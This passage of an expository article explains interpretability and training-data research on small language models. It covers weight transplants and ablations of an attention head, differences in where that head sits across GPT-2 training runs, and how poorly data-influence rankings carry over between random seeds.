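After the floor, the head had to learn a different computation rather than just strengthen the one it had. When Dahiya and Blondin multiplied its output at the floor by 16, the smallest model still chose the correct name on only 36.3 per cent of prompts.

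The transplant copies the head's weights from the last checkpoint, so it includes every change to the head after the floor, over about 141,000 steps in the smallest model, and can't show when the head learned this computation. The sharp rise in attention suggests that much of the learning took place within the first thousand of those steps. Copying the weights from step 3,000 would test this. The transplant also tests only whether the weight changes are sufficient. Testing whether they are necessary would require putting the floor version of the head into the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin instead replaced the head's output with an average. This lowered the 160M model's logit difference from 3.79 to 1.13, but the model still gave the correct name the higher logit on 78 per cent of prompts.

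### What carries over to another training run

A location found in one training run may not hold in another. Dahiya and Blondin also examined two versions of GPT-2 small from separate training runs. In both, information about the repeated name was harmful early in training, before the suppressing head had any effect. But the suppressing head was the eleventh head of layer 10 in one model and the eighth head of the same layer in the other.

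Research on training data has found a similar difference between broad patterns and exact locations. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and synthetic arithmetic. They used MAGIC to estimate how much removing each 512-token block of training data would change the loss on test problems. Like Loss Change Allocation, MAGIC follows the path of a training run, working backwards through its updates, but it scores blocks of data rather than weights.

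The scores were accurate over short stretches of a single run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed sets of blocks, retrained the model from the same checkpoint and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. In a 152-million-parameter model, the median rank correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99 over four 100-step stretches. Over a full run of a smaller model, it was only about 0.2, even after the researchers had prevented numerical overflow.

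But the rankings of blocks did not carry over to other runs. A random seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. In the smaller model, rankings from different seeds had correlations of 0.00 to 0.08, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the batch size or optimiser while keeping the same blocks gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. The retraining checks kept the starting point and the order of the data fixed, so they tested the scores only on the run that produced them.

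Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. When the researchers removed all the worked examples and retrained the larger model with three seeds, it solved none of the 200 test problems with any seed. After they removed the same amount of data at random, it solved an average of 148. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which may account for part of this effect.

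*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) scores each training example by how far its update moves the model towards the model's final weights. For most of the first 70,000 steps, about 0 to 1 per cent of examples moved the model away from its final weights, compared with 8 to 10 per cent near the end. This measure has the same limitation as the size of a weight change, because moving towards the final weights need not improve any particular capability.

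The correlations of 0.00 to 0.08 concern which blocks of data mattered, not which weights changed as the model learned arithmetic. Two runs could learn the skill in the same layers or in different heads, however similar their data rankings are. Researchers would have to compare weight credits or transplants across seeds to find out. To compare single neurons, they would first have to match neurons between the runs, because different random starting weights can give the same role to neurons in different positions.
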